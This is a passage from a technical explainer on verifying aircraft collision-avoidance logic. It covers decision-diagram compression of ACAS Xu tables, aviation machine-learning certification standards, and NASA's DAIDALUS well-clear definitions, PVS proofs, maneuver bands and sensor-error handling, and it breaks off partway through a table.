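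Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB. A list that uses half a byte per cut-point, enough for nine advisories, would still be smaller, at 17.4 MiB. The experiment therefore shows that safety nets can correct vertical networks, but not that they save memory on these two systems. The memory comparison might be different for the full ACAS Xu, where the team estimates that a comparable grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792.

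### Storing the table as a decision diagram

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the tables without using a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a structure of yes-or-no tests that gives exactly the same answers as the table but stores repeated patterns only once.

Take an invented table with three yes-or-no inputs: whether the intruder is ahead, whether it is fast and whether it is near. The table advises a turn if the intruder is near and also either ahead or fast. In all other cases it gives COC. Asking the three questions in order produces a tree with seven tests: one for "ahead", two for "fast" and four for "near". Two rules shrink it:

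- **Remove a test that makes no difference.** If the intruder is neither ahead nor fast, the answer is COC whether or not it is near.
- **Merge identical parts.** The other three "near" tests lead to the same results, so the diagram needs only one of them. After that merger, the speed of an intruder ahead makes no difference either, so that test also goes.

Three tests remain:

```
AHEAD? ── yes ──→ NEAR? ── yes ──→ turn
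  │                 ↑ └─── no ───→ COC
  no                │
  ↓                 │
FAST? ── yes ───────┘
  └── no ────────────────────────→ COC
```

The order of the tests affects how many are needed. Checking "ahead", then "near", then "fast" would require four, because the "near" test leads to different results depending on whether the intruder is ahead.

The real diagrams work the same way with 30 inputs. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each quantity and write the numbers in binary, so that each digit becomes a yes-or-no test. They use Gray code, a version of binary in which consecutive numbers differ by only one digit. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, but in Gray code they are 010 and 110. Neighboring encounters usually have the same advisory, so Gray code gives the diagram more patterns to merge.

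They first build a separate diagram for each of the five advisories to determine whether the table gives that advisory. Every encounter has exactly one advisory, so they can drop the largest diagram. If the table gives none of the other four advisories, it must give the fifth. They then combine the remaining four diagrams into one. Software also searches for an order that needs fewer tests. For the table used after a strong right turn, reordering reduced the number of tests from 902,180 to 483,638.

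### Size and lookup time

ACAS Xu has a separate turn table for each of the five possible previous advisories. Boniol and colleagues compared these tables with their diagrams and with the 45 prototype networks:

| | Score table | Networks alone | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for each previous advisory | 944 MB | 0.5 MB | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |
| Average lookup on a desktop computer | 123 µs | 1.6 µs | 0.5 µs |
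| Slowest lookup on a desktop computer | 8.0 ms | 3.0 ms | 2.6 ms |

The five diagrams total 11.9 MB, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. Much of this reduction comes from leaving out the scores, but even a plain list of the best advisories would take about 94 MB for each previous advisory, at least 33 times the size of the corresponding diagram. Unlike the diagrams, the two new safety nets are no smaller than a plain list.

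The team turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code's output against every table entry, and all of them matched. Like the 2026 safety nets, the diagrams use the nearest cut-point, so the exact match does not extend to interpolated advice.

The five prototype networks that the team tested agreed with the table 92% to 99% of the time where it gives COC, but only 57% to 70% of the time where it advises a turn. Average accuracy hides this weakness because COC covers so much of the table. Some of the disagreement may arise because the networks were trained on an early version of the table, while Boniol and colleagues describe the table they used as the certified one.

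On four small embedded computers, a lookup took 3 to 7 µs on average with the diagrams and 72 to 514 µs with the networks. The slowest network lookup took 16 ms. ACAS Xu makes a decision once a second, so either method is fast enough for a single lookup. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took longer than 2.2 µs, but it used over 70% of the chip's internal memory. The timing tests covered only one of the five diagrams, so the full set would probably not fit on the chip.

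### Properties that the table violates

A decision diagram also makes it practical to check the table itself. The user writes a property as another diagram, and the software combines the two to find every entry that violates it. If there are none, the property holds at all of the table's nearly 90 million cut-points for that previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties this way, and some of them failed:

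| Property | Networks in 2017 | Table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4: COC never scores lowest in certain close encounters | Held on all 42 checked | Hold |
| 5: strong right for a near intruder from the left | Held on the one checked | Fails after weak right and strong right |
| 6, 9 and 10: a particular advisory in each region | Held on the one checked for each | Hold |
| 7: no strong turn with large vertical separation | Unfinished | Fails after weak left and weak right |
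| 8: COC or weak left with large vertical separation, after weak left | Violated on the one checked | Holds |

A network violated property 8, which the table satisfies. The compression may have introduced this error, but the difference could also come from encounters between cut-points or from the version of the table. The table itself violates properties 5 and 7, so a perfect copy would too. These violations may mean that some of the table's advice is bad or that the experts' rules were too strict.

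Boniol and colleagues also report that properties 1 and 2 fail for three of the five tables. These results are harder to interpret because both properties concern the score for COC, which the diagrams do not store, and they do not explain how they translated the properties.

The team also proved a new property that compares two inputs. If an intruder approaches from directly behind and is no faster than the ownship, the table gives COC. They argue that diagrams handle such comparisons better than the box-shaped regions common in neural network verification. But this comparison is linear, so a solver such as Reluplex could also include it.

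### Whether a neural network is still needed

Boniol and colleagues call decision diagrams "a compelling alternative" to neural networks for this job. The argument is strong for one intruder, because the diagrams match every entry without a safety net, use little memory and make it easy to find the entries that violate a rule.

With several intruders, ACAS Xu needs the scores. Suppose these are the scores for two intruders, and lower is better:

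| Advisory | First intruder | Second intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 1 | 9 |
| Strong right | 9 | 1 |
| Weak left | 4 | 4 |

The diagram would return "strong left" for the first intruder and "strong right" for the second, with no way to choose between them. With the scores, the system could identify "weak left" as the best compromise, either by adding the two scores for each action or by comparing the worse of the two. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. Without scores, the system also cannot apply the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight.

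The networks by Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation, because they learned only the best advisory. The original 45 networks do output scores, so they could be useful when there are several intruders. But the box check in a safety net covers only which advisory is best against a single intruder. Adding two sets of slightly wrong scores, one for each intruder, could still lead to a different advisory from the table's. For now, decision diagrams can replace the networks when there is one intruder, but neither method has been shown to reproduce the table's advice when there are several.

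### A standard for machine learning in aircraft

Existing aviation standards call for engineers to trace software back to written requirements, which they cannot do for the individual weights of a trained network. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards organizations EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing a standard to fill this gap. SAE calls it ARP6983 (formerly AS6983), and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

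*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) shows how a safety net might meet it. The paper uses an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to evidence. The table is the requirement, the proofs show where the networks meet it, and the safety net handles the remaining cases. Several of the researchers belong to the committee, but they warn that their argument follows an unpublished draft and may have to change.

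Christensen and colleagues instead match their evidence to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). One objective is to set a limit on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than on its training data. They argue that the gap is zero because they checked every cut-point. This holds for a system that rounds its inputs, but a regulator would still have to accept rounding in place of interpolation.

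A decision diagram is not trained, so the machine learning standard should not apply to it. Its developers could presumably follow DO-178C, the ordinary standard for aviation software, but they would have to justify 1.5 million lines of generated code.

The new standard is running late. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, slides, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a companion report on use cases is due in June 2027.

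After the standard is published, regulators must still recognize it as an acceptable means of compliance before it can serve as a route to certification, according to *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*. EASA is still changing its guidance. In June 2026, it opened a ten-week consultation on a new version that covers more kinds of AI. By September, it was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

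## DAIDALUS and its proofs in PVS

For DAIDALUS, NASA's formal methods group first helped settle the requirement, a mathematical definition of "well clear", and then wrote algorithms that it could prove correct against that definition. The researchers who verified ACAS X and its compressed versions started instead from an existing table.

### From a pilot's judgment to a formula

Under US flight rules, a pilot who must give way to another aircraft may not pass over, under or ahead of it "unless well clear". *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems* (Muñoz, 2015) lists this as one of two rules that detect and avoid must satisfy. The rule gives no distance and leaves the pilot to judge by looking out of the window. A remote pilot has no such view, and software needs a test that gives a definite answer for any two positions and velocities.

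Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2015) write in *DAIDALUS* that the protected volume had to be large enough not to alarm controllers or other pilots, but small enough not to disrupt traffic. It also had to work alongside the collision avoidance equipment on other aircraft. The Sense and Avoid Science and Research Panel considered several candidate definitions of the volume. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, recalls that the discussion at first drew on experiments, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. NASA then proposed properties that a good definition should have, and began proving or disproving that each candidate had them.

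### The definition

The definition compares five quantities with fixed thresholds. By default, DAIDALUS uses the values below, which RTCA chose for DO-365 (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018, *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*). These values apply away from airports.

| Quantity | Meaning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Range *r* | Horizontal distance now | DMOD = 4,000 ft |
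| Horizontal miss distance *d* | Smallest horizontal distance if both aircraft fly straight | HMD = 4,000 ft |
| Modified tau, τmod | Estimated time to closest approach | TAUMOD = 35 s |
| Height difference *h* | Vertical distance now | ZTHR = 450 ft |
| Time to co-altitude, *t*coa | Time until the aircraft are at the same altitude | TCOA = 0 s |

Two aircraft violate well clear when both of these conditions hold:

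- **Horizontal:** *r* ≤ DMOD, or (*d* ≤ HMD and 0 ≤ τmod ≤ TAUMOD)
- **Vertical:** |*h*| ≤ ZTHR, or 0 ≤ *t*coa ≤ TCOA

To calculate the horizontal quantities, let **s** be the ownship's horizontal position relative to the intruder and **v** its relative velocity. The product **s**·**v** is negative when the aircraft are converging. The closest approach comes after −(**s**·**v**)/*v*² seconds, and *d* is the distance at that moment. For converging aircraft,

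τmod = (DMOD² − *r*²)/(**s**·**v**).

The definition sets τmod to −1 for aircraft that are not converging, so the time test fails. It treats *t*coa the same way. With TCOA at zero, the vertical time test never applies, because aircraft converging from different altitudes always need more than zero seconds to meet. The vertical condition is then a height difference of 450 ft or less.

The panel based these thresholds partly on a required probability of an NMAC, according to Lincoln Laboratory (2019). That requirement is a judgment about risk in real traffic. NASA's theorems leave the thresholds as symbols, so the proofs neither depend on that judgment nor support it.

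### A head-on encounter

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude approach head-on at a closing speed of 500 ft/s. The miss distance is zero and **s**·**v** is −500*r*, so they lose well clear when

(*r*² − 4,000²)/(500*r*) = 35, or *r*² − 17,500*r* − 16,000,000 = 0.

The positive solution is *r* = 18,371 ft, about three nautical miles. The aircraft would meet 36.7 seconds later. They are not well clear again until eight seconds after they pass, when they are more than 4,000 ft apart.

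In the earlier CL1500 case, which has the same closing speed, the advisory was provably safe beyond 5,606 ft if the pilot responded immediately. A remote pilot therefore loses well-clear status long before a last-resort climb becomes urgent.

The distance changes with the closing speed:

| Closing speed | Distance at which well clear is lost | Time before the aircraft would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ft/s | 4,365 ft | 218 s |
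| 100 ft/s | 6,116 ft | 61 s |
| 500 ft/s | 18,371 ft | 37 s |
| 1,000 ft/s | 35,451 ft | 35 s |

The boundary is close to a fixed time of 35 seconds at high speeds and a fixed distance of 4,000 ft at low speeds. A purely time-based rule would let slowly converging aircraft come dangerously close, because at 20 ft/s, 35 seconds corresponds to only 700 ft.

### A family of definitions

Modified tau, which comes from TCAS, is only one way to estimate the time left. *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS* (Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, 2014) studies four definitions of well clear that differ only in this estimate. The last column below gives the area of the violation zone in the paper's example encounter, with thresholds of one nautical mile and 30 seconds.

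| Time estimate | How it works | Well clear lost in the head-on case | Area in NASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | Range divided by closing rate | 17,500 ft | 5.7 square nmi |
| Time to closest approach | Exact time for straight flight | 17,500 ft | 5.9 square nmi |
| Modified tau | Tau adjusted for DMOD | 18,371 ft | 6.1 square nmi |
| Time to entry point | Time until the range reaches DMOD | 21,500 ft | 6.7 square nmi |

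Muñoz and colleagues proved that, with common thresholds, any state that violates one of these definitions also violates all those below it in the table.

DAIDALUS's developers stated and proved their theorems in PVS (the Prototype Verification System), an interactive theorem prover. Its higher-order logic allows statements about all functions of some kind as well as all numbers. They proved, for example, that whenever a function for estimating time gives the same value for both aircraft, both also get the same verdict on whether they are well clear. *From Formal Requirements to Highly Assured Software for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* argues that simpler logics allow more automatic proof but cannot express the complex requirements of uncrewed aircraft.

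### Symmetry and inclusion

A definition is symmetric if it always gives the same result for both aircraft. Without symmetry, one pilot might maneuver while the other sees no problem, and Dutle notes that one aircraft would carry more of the burden. All four definitions are symmetric because exchanging the aircraft turns **s** into −**s** and **v** into −**v**, which leaves the range, the miss distance and every time estimate unchanged.

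A plausible definition can easily lack this property. Suppose the protected zone is an ellipse that extends 2 nmi ahead of and behind an aircraft, but only 1 nmi to each side. The ownship flies north, and an intruder 1.5 nmi ahead of it flies east. The ownship would register a violation because the intruder is inside its ellipse. The intruder would not, because the ownship is 1.5 nmi to its right and so outside its ellipse.

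Inclusion means that the well-clear zone contains the zone in which TCAS issues an advisory. Aircraft have therefore lost well clear by the time TCAS issues one, so a remote pilot can act before a TCAS advisory makes an intruder suddenly climb or descend. TCAS uses the same formula with its own thresholds, so inclusion holds if every well-clear threshold is at least as large as its TCAS counterpart.

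The default values do not meet that condition, because the vertical time threshold is zero in the DO-365 definition but not in TCAS. Suppose the TCAS threshold is 25 seconds, and an intruder is 1,000 ft above a level ownship and descending at 50 ft/s. The intruder will reach the ownship's altitude in 20 seconds, which satisfies the TCAS vertical test. But the aircraft are still more than 450 ft apart vertically, so they remain well clear. They would lose well clear 11 seconds later, and DAIDALUS can reduce the problem by predicting this loss in advance. *Characterizing the Effects of a Vertical Time Threshold* (Upchurch, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) treats compatibility with existing collision avoidance systems as a requirement for any definition of well clear.

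### Local convexity

A definition is locally convex if two aircraft that fly straight violate it during at most one unbroken period. Without this property, an alert could disappear and return even though neither aircraft had maneuvered. A pilot might take the gap to mean that the danger had passed.

The definition based on plain tau lacks this property. In the 2014 example, the ownship flies at 150 knots and the intruder at 350 knots, and they will pass 0.98 nmi apart after 103 seconds. The thresholds are 1 nmi for distance and 30 seconds for time.

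| Time (s) | Distance (nmi) | Tau (s) | Verdict with tau | Modified tau (s) | Verdict with modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.49 | 39.4 | Well clear | 33.0 | Well clear |
| 91 | 1.29 | 28.7 | Violation | 11.5 | Violation |
| 98 | 1.04 | 43.4 | Well clear | 3.5 | Violation |
| 105 | 0.98 | not converging | Violation | not converging | Violation |

With tau, the violation stops at 93 seconds and returns at 100, while the aircraft are still converging. The two formulas show why. With *t* seconds left until closest approach and a relative speed of *v*,

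tau = *t* + *d*²/(*v*²*t*)

τmod = *t* − (DMOD² − *d*²)/(*v*²*t*).

As *t* approaches zero, the fraction in the first formula grows without limit, so tau rises again just before the aircraft pass. In the second formula, the fraction is subtracted, so modified tau falls steadily as long as *d* is no greater than DMOD. It reaches zero when the range equals DMOD, and the distance test then applies until the aircraft separate again. The horizontal violation is therefore one unbroken period. The period when the aircraft are within 450 ft vertically is also unbroken, so the overlap of the two is too.

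Muñoz and colleagues proved in PVS that the three definitions other than tau are locally convex for all threshold values. They also proved that the tau definition violates local convexity for some thresholds.

In his 2015 slides, Muñoz writes that the panel came to regard inclusion, symmetry and local convexity as necessary for any definition, and that these properties "helped to discard 2 of 3 proposed definitions". He does not identify the two definitions or the properties they lacked, so the tau example only illustrates how a definition can fail. This is also NASA's account of its own influence. Still, this use of proof is notable because it affected the choice of a safety standard before anyone had built equipment to meet it.

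### Predicting a loss of well clear

The first DAIDALUS algorithm, detection, predicts when two aircraft will violate well clear. It takes the aircraft's relative position and velocity, and a lookahead interval from B to T seconds. It returns one interval, from *t*in to *t*out, or an empty interval if it predicts no violation.

Suppose the aircraft in the head-on encounter start 40,000 ft apart. The intruder is 2,000 ft higher, and the height difference shrinks by 25 ft/s. With a lookahead of 120 seconds, the calculation has three parts:

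1. **Vertical.** The height difference falls to 450 ft after 1,550/25 = 62 seconds. It exceeds 450 ft again, with the intruder now below, after 98 seconds.
2. **Horizontal.** Setting modified tau equal to 35 at a future time *t* gives a quadratic equation, here *t*² − 125*t* + 3,536 = 0. Its smaller solution, 43.3 seconds, is when the horizontal violation starts. It ends when the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart after passing, at 88 seconds.
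3. **Overlap.** Both conditions hold from 62 to 88 seconds, so the algorithm returns [62, 88].

The correctness theorem covers all relative states, all lookahead intervals with 0 ≤ B < T, and every time *t* between B and T:

WCV(**s** + *t***v**, *h* + *tv*ₕ, **v**, *v*ₕ) ⇔ *t*in ≤ *t* ≤ *t*out

WCV stands for well-clear violation, and *v*ₕ is the rate at which the height difference changes. The double arrow means "if and only if", so the returned interval contains every moment of violation in the lookahead period and no other moments. The theorem therefore rules out both missed violations and false predictions.

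The theorem assumes that the input positions and velocities are exact and that neither aircraft changes its velocity. It applies to the three locally convex definitions. No such theorem could hold for plain tau, because a single interval cannot represent two separate violations.

### Maneuver bands

Besides detecting conflicts, DAIDALUS calculates bands that show the remote pilot how to avoid them. Bands are ranges of track (direction over the ground), ground speed, vertical speed and altitude. DAIDALUS marks a maneuver CONFLICT if the maneuver would lead to a loss of well clear within the lookahead time, and NONE otherwise. The pilot can choose any maneuver marked NONE.

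To find the track bands, the algorithm starts at the current track and works outward in each direction, by default in steps of 1°. For each track, it calculates where the ownship would be after turning that far at a constant rate, then projects both aircraft in straight lines for the rest of the lookahead time. If detection finds a violation on the straight part, the algorithm marks that track CONFLICT. If a violation occurs during the turn, the algorithm also marks all tracks farther in that direction, because the ownship would have to pass through the violation to reach them.

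Take the head-on encounter at 40,000 ft again, but with both aircraft level at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 300 ft/s. With the default turn rate of 3° per second, default accelerations of 2 m/s² and a lookahead of 120 seconds, the bands are:

| Maneuver | CONFLICT | First step that keeps well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left or right | Up to 14° | 15° |
| Climb or descend | Up to 630 ft/min | 640 ft/min |
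| Change ground speed | Every speed from 0 to 700 knots | None |

A 15° turn gives a miss distance of about 4,045 ft, just above the threshold. No speed change helps, because the intruder would still fly straight at the ownship.

With several intruders, the algorithm combines their bands. If one intruder's band rules out tracks from 14° left to 14° right, and another's rules out tracks from 10° to 40° right, then every track from 14° left to 40° right is marked CONFLICT. The ACAS Xu decision diagrams cannot combine their advice this way.

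Muñoz and colleagues describe the theorem for track bands in words. In symbols, for each track *u* that the algorithm tests,

*u* is CONFLICT ⇔ for some intruder *i* and some *t* in [0, T], WCV(ownᵤ(*t*), intᵢ(*t*)).

Here ownᵤ is the ownship's path as it turns to *u* and then flies straight, and intᵢ is the straight path of intruder *i*. Dutle states the half that matters most for safety as a lemma: a maneuver marked NONE leads to no conflict along its path within the lookahead time.

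The theorem covers only one path for each maneuver. If the pilot in the example turns 15° at 1.5° per second instead of 3° per second, the miss distance falls to about 3,915 ft and the aircraft are no longer well clear. Engineers therefore must set the turn rate to suit the aircraft, and NASA supplies separate configurations for 1.5° and 3° per second.

DAIDALUS makes up for some of this by recomputing the bands whenever it receives new positions. A pilot who turns too slowly would see the band widen and could turn farther. But the theorem covers each prediction separately, so it does not establish that a pilot who follows a series of changing bands will stay well clear throughout.

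### Recovery bands

If the pilot waits too long, every maneuver is a CONFLICT. In the example, the track bands reach this point when the aircraft are about 22,200 ft apart. The aircraft will remain well clear for nearly eight more seconds, but a turn at 3° per second can no longer increase the miss distance in time. A display that marked every direction as forbidden would be correct, but it would not help the pilot choose one.

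DAIDALUS then switches to recovery bands, which contain maneuvers that regain well clear as soon as possible. The algorithm tries increasing recovery times until it finds the smallest time *t*ᵣ at which some maneuver works. Until *t*ᵣ, the maneuver must also keep a smaller minimum separation, with horizontal distance D and vertical distance H. In the 2015 version, D and H defaulted to the TCAS thresholds.

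For a maneuver marked RECOVERY, the guarantee from Muñoz and colleagues has two parts:

- For 0 ≤ *t* < *t*ᵣ, the aircraft are at least D apart horizontally or at least H apart vertically.
- For *t*ᵣ ≤ *t* ≤ T, there is no well-clear violation.

Suppose the pilot in the example does nothing until the aircraft are 20,000 ft apart. Turning at 3° per second, the ownship loses well clear after about three seconds and regains it after about 11 seconds, when it has turned 34°. If it then flies straight, it passes about 4,010 ft from the intruder. The recovery bands therefore contain turns of 34° or more to either side. A 20° turn would also increase the miss distance, but not enough to regain well clear before the aircraft pass.

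The trajectory assumptions are the same as for ordinary bands. The guarantee also applies only if a recovery maneuver exists. If none exists, the 2015 algorithm marks the entire range CONFLICT. In version 2, NASA added an option that shrinks the minimum separation step by step until a maneuver works or the volume is as small as the NMAC zone. If no maneuver works even then, DAIDALUS reports that no recovery is available.

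### Alert levels

Bands show the pilot which maneuvers to avoid, and alerts show how urgent the situation is. DAIDALUS applies the well-clear formula with several sets of thresholds, each defining a volume with its own alerting time. It returns the most severe level *i* for which detection predicts a violation of volume *i* within T*ᵢ* seconds, or zero if there is none. The calculation assumes that both aircraft fly straight.

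An earlier presentation with the same title (Muñoz, 2015) gives thresholds for a trial version with four levels. TAUMOD is 35 seconds at all four levels. The last column applies these thresholds to the head-on encounter at 500 ft/s and equal altitude.

| Level | Horizontal threshold | Vertical threshold | Alerting time | Alert starts before the aircraft would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 nmi | 1,200 ft | 85 s | 128 s |
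| 2 | 1.0 nmi | 700 ft | 75 s | 114 s |
| 3 | 0.75 nmi | 450 ft | 75 s | 112 s |
| 4 | 0.75 nmi | 450 ft | 25 s | 62 s |

Levels 2 and 3 start almost together here because the aircraft are at the same altitude. If both were flying horizontally, 600 ft apart vertically, the alert would not rise above level 2. The configuration for DO-365A, a later edition of the standard, has only three levels: preventive, corrective and warning.

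Each volume has to contain the next, more severe one for the levels to rise in order. Dutle calls this property extensibility, meaning that smaller thresholds produce a volume nested inside the larger one. He also lists convergence, which requires the violation period to include the moment of closest approach, so that an alert does not end while the aircraft are still converging.

Convergence can fail if designers widen some thresholds and not others. Suppose they set HMD to 6,000 ft to catch wider misses but leave DMOD at 4,000 ft. Two aircraft at the same altitude have a relative speed of 200 ft/s and will pass 5,000 ft apart. Since *d* is now greater than DMOD, modified tau behaves like plain tau and rises before the aircraft pass:

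τmod = *t* + 225/*t*.

Modified tau is at most 35 seconds only between 26.5 and 8.5 seconds before closest approach, so the violation ends while the aircraft are 5,280 ft apart and still converging. With both thresholds at 6,000 ft, the violation would start 41.6 seconds before closest approach and last until 16.6 seconds after. The algorithms in the DAIDALUS papers assume that HMD and DMOD are equal, which rules out this failure.

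Muñoz and Narkawicz (2016), in *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft*, report that formal analysis explained and corrected unexpected behavior in the alerting logic. The US standards organization adopted the resulting recommendation.

Another theorem connects the alerts to the bands. For the same volume and lookahead time,

DAIDALUS issues an alert ⇔ the ownship's current trajectory is in a CONFLICT band.

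Dutle calls this guidance coordination. Without it, a pilot could receive a warning while the display showed the current course as safe, or see the current course marked as a conflict with no alert. Both calculations project the current course as a straight line, so they should agree, but they are coded separately, with their own steps and special cases. The theorem shows that they agree in the PVS model.

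### Geometry written to be proved

DAIDALUS is easier to verify than ACAS X largely because NASA designed it to use the same short formulas in every encounter. One proof therefore covers every real-valued position and velocity. Jeannin's team had to check the ACAS X table one cut-point at a time, which left out the states in between. DAIDALUS also uses a grid to compute its bands, but that grid consists of the maneuvers the algorithm tries, not the encounters it handles.

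The mathematics is also simpler than in the ACAS X proofs, because the aircraft in DAIDALUS follow paths with known formulas, such as a straight line or a turn at a constant rate. The proofs can therefore work directly with positions at time *t*. The ACAS X theorems need differential equations and an invariant because they must hold for a pilot who can keep changing the aircraft's acceleration.

The DAIDALUS theorems hold for any permitted threshold values, so they still apply when engineers change a threshold. By contrast, each new ACAS X table requires comparing every entry with the safe regions again. NASA includes the DAIDALUS proofs in its public PVS library.

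This simplicity limits DAIDALUS, whose bands assume that an intruder will fly straight, while the ACAS X optimization allows for maneuvers. If two aircraft fly side by side 12,000 ft apart at the same speed, DAIDALUS predicts no conflict on the current course, even if intruders often turn at that point. It reacts only after a turn begins, whereas a system with a probabilistic model could respond to the risk in advance.

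The safe-region theorem for ACAS X concerns the outcome of an encounter, whereas the DAIDALUS theorems show that a band or alert correctly describes what would happen on specified paths. The remote pilot still chooses the maneuver, and proving the whole encounter safe would also require a model of how that pilot uses the bands and how the intruder responds.

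## From the PVS proofs to the RTCA standard and running software

The theorems about DAIDALUS concern functions written in PVS, but an aircraft would run a version in an ordinary programming language. NASA publishes one in Java and one in C++. A mistake in the translation could make either program behave differently from the algorithms that NASA proved correct.

### Running the model and the code side by side

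Muñoz and colleagues looked for such slips with model animation, in which they ran the PVS functions and the translated code on the same inputs and compared the outputs. The inputs came from 95 encounters that the US Air Force, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA had designed to be difficult for a detect-and-avoid (DAA) system. The encounters average 180 time steps each, which gives about 17,000 situations. The team tested each encounter once with conflict bands only and once with recovery bands.

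Some outputs, such as whether two aircraft are well clear, are yes or no and therefore easy to compare. Bands are harder because rounding can shift their edges slightly. The team therefore checked whether the model and the code agreed at 400 random points in each band, and counted the bands as different if more than 1% of the points disagreed. By that measure, the bands differed in fewer than 0.1% of the time steps.

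The tolerance is stricter for narrow bands than for wide ones. If one edge of a 30° band is wrong by 1°, about 13 of the 400 points disagree, and the test reports a difference. In a 182° band, the same error affects only about two points and would usually pass.

Model animation tests the code against a proved model but doesn't prove the code, so a mistake that appears only in untested situations could remain.

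### Rounding errors

As with the neural networks, the proofs use exact real numbers, while the programs use rounded floating-point numbers. Suppose two aircraft are closing at 500 ft/s and will pass exactly 4,000 ft apart, the default limit for the miss distance *d*. To decide whether they will lose well clear, the detection algorithm calculates

Δ = *v*² × (4,000² − *d*²)

and predicts a horizontal violation only if Δ is at least zero. Here it is exactly zero, so the PVS function predicts a violation that lasts 35 seconds. In the program, rounding could make Δ slightly negative, and the predicted violation would disappear.

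That error is harmless in practice because it matters only for miss distances within a billionth of a foot of the limit, and no sensor is that precise. But the comparison with the model doesn't establish that every rounding error in the program is so small. That would require proving a bound on the error in each calculation.

NASA has done this for some related software. *ICAROUS*, by Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, describes functions that detect when a drone is about to cross a geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. The PVS proofs of these functions allow for bounded errors in computer arithmetic, but they do not cover the DAIDALUS bands.

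### What adoption by RTCA meant

RTCA's Special Committee 228 chose DAIDALUS as the reference implementation for DO-365, the US performance standard for DAA equipment, and included it in Appendix G. A reference implementation is a working example that engineers can run to see how software can meet the requirements. NASA calls its version 1 code a prototype and does not warrant that it is free of errors.

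Manufacturers do not have to use DAIDALUS. RTCA says in the ACAS Xu standard that DO-365 sets performance requirements but "does not prescribe a particular algorithm". ACAS Xu is another way to comply, though its standard does prescribe the algorithms, down to code in the Julia programming language. A manufacturer can also write new DAA logic and show that it performs well enough. NASA's theorems would not apply to that logic, even if it passed every test in DO-365.

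RTCA has revised the standard several times:

| Edition | Main content or change |
|---|---|
| DO-365 (May 2017) | Larger uncrewed aircraft on their way to or from high-altitude or special-use airspace |
| DO-365A (March 2020) | Adds approaches and departures, and longer flights at lower altitudes |
| DO-365B | Minor changes to existing functions |
| DO-365C (September 2022) | Adds camera-based sensors and covers all phases of flight |
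| DO-365C Change 1 (March 2025) | Adds a class of air-to-air radar for equipment based on ACAS Xu |
| DO-365D (due December 2026) | Adds a class of equipment for ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version |

GlobalSpec's catalog gives the scopes of the first two editions. RTCA's *January Plenaries* describes the changes in DO-365C, whose full title is *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022). The March 2025 date for Change 1 comes from a draft of the FAA's *TSO-C212a* (2025), an order on radar equipment.

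DO-365C with Change 1 is the current edition in 2026. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026), approved in March, schedules DO-365D for December. The FAA's current order on DAA equipment, TSO-C211a, incorporates Change 1, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. The FAA (2025) plans to use DO-365D in the next version of that order.

### Different volumes for different aircraft

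Version 1 of DAIDALUS applied the same alerter, NASA's term for a set of well-clear volumes and alerting times, to every intruder. One alerter doesn't suit every situation, because aircraft near an airport routinely fly closer together than aircraft en route.

Narkawicz and colleagues describe how DAIDALUS version 2 supports several alerters and can switch between them in flight. The software can apply one alerter to all traffic, for example when the ownship enters the area around an airport, or a separate one to each intruder, such as one with a smaller volume for a light, slow aircraft than for an airliner.

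This complicates the bands, which combine the results for all intruders. In version 1, a single volume determined when to switch to recovery bands. In version 2, engineers label the volumes in each alerter "far", "mid" or "near" and choose which label triggers recovery. DAIDALUS switches when every maneuver would lead into a volume with that label for at least one intruder.

### How sensor error enters the calculation

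The original theorems assume exact positions and velocities. Version 2 of DAIDALUS can also take the standard deviation of each measurement and the correlation between errors in different directions. It uses them to calculate how far the true values might be from the reported ones.

For an aircraft's horizontal position, the possible errors form an ellipse. DAIDALUS finds the ellipse's longest direction and multiplies the standard deviation in that direction by a factor that engineers choose. Mathematically, the error limit is

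*z* × √λ,

where *z* is the chosen factor and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the table that describes the errors and their correlation.

Suppose an intruder's position has a standard deviation of 100 ft east–west and 60 ft north–south, with no correlation. The largest eigenvalue is 100², so a factor of 2 gives a limit of 200 ft. If the ownship's limit is 60 ft, DAIDALUS adds the two and allows for a relative position error of up to 260 ft. It calculates limits for altitude, vertical speed and horizontal velocity in a similar way.

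Velocity errors need special treatment because their effect grows with time. Suppose the aircraft in this example have a relative speed of 500 ft/s and a reported miss distance of 5,000 ft. Their combined standard deviation for horizontal velocity is 5 ft/s.

| Distance between aircraft | Velocity factor | Velocity error allowed | Smallest possible miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 ft | 2 | 10 ft/s | 3,945 ft |
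| 20,000 ft | 2 | 10 ft/s | 4,352 ft |
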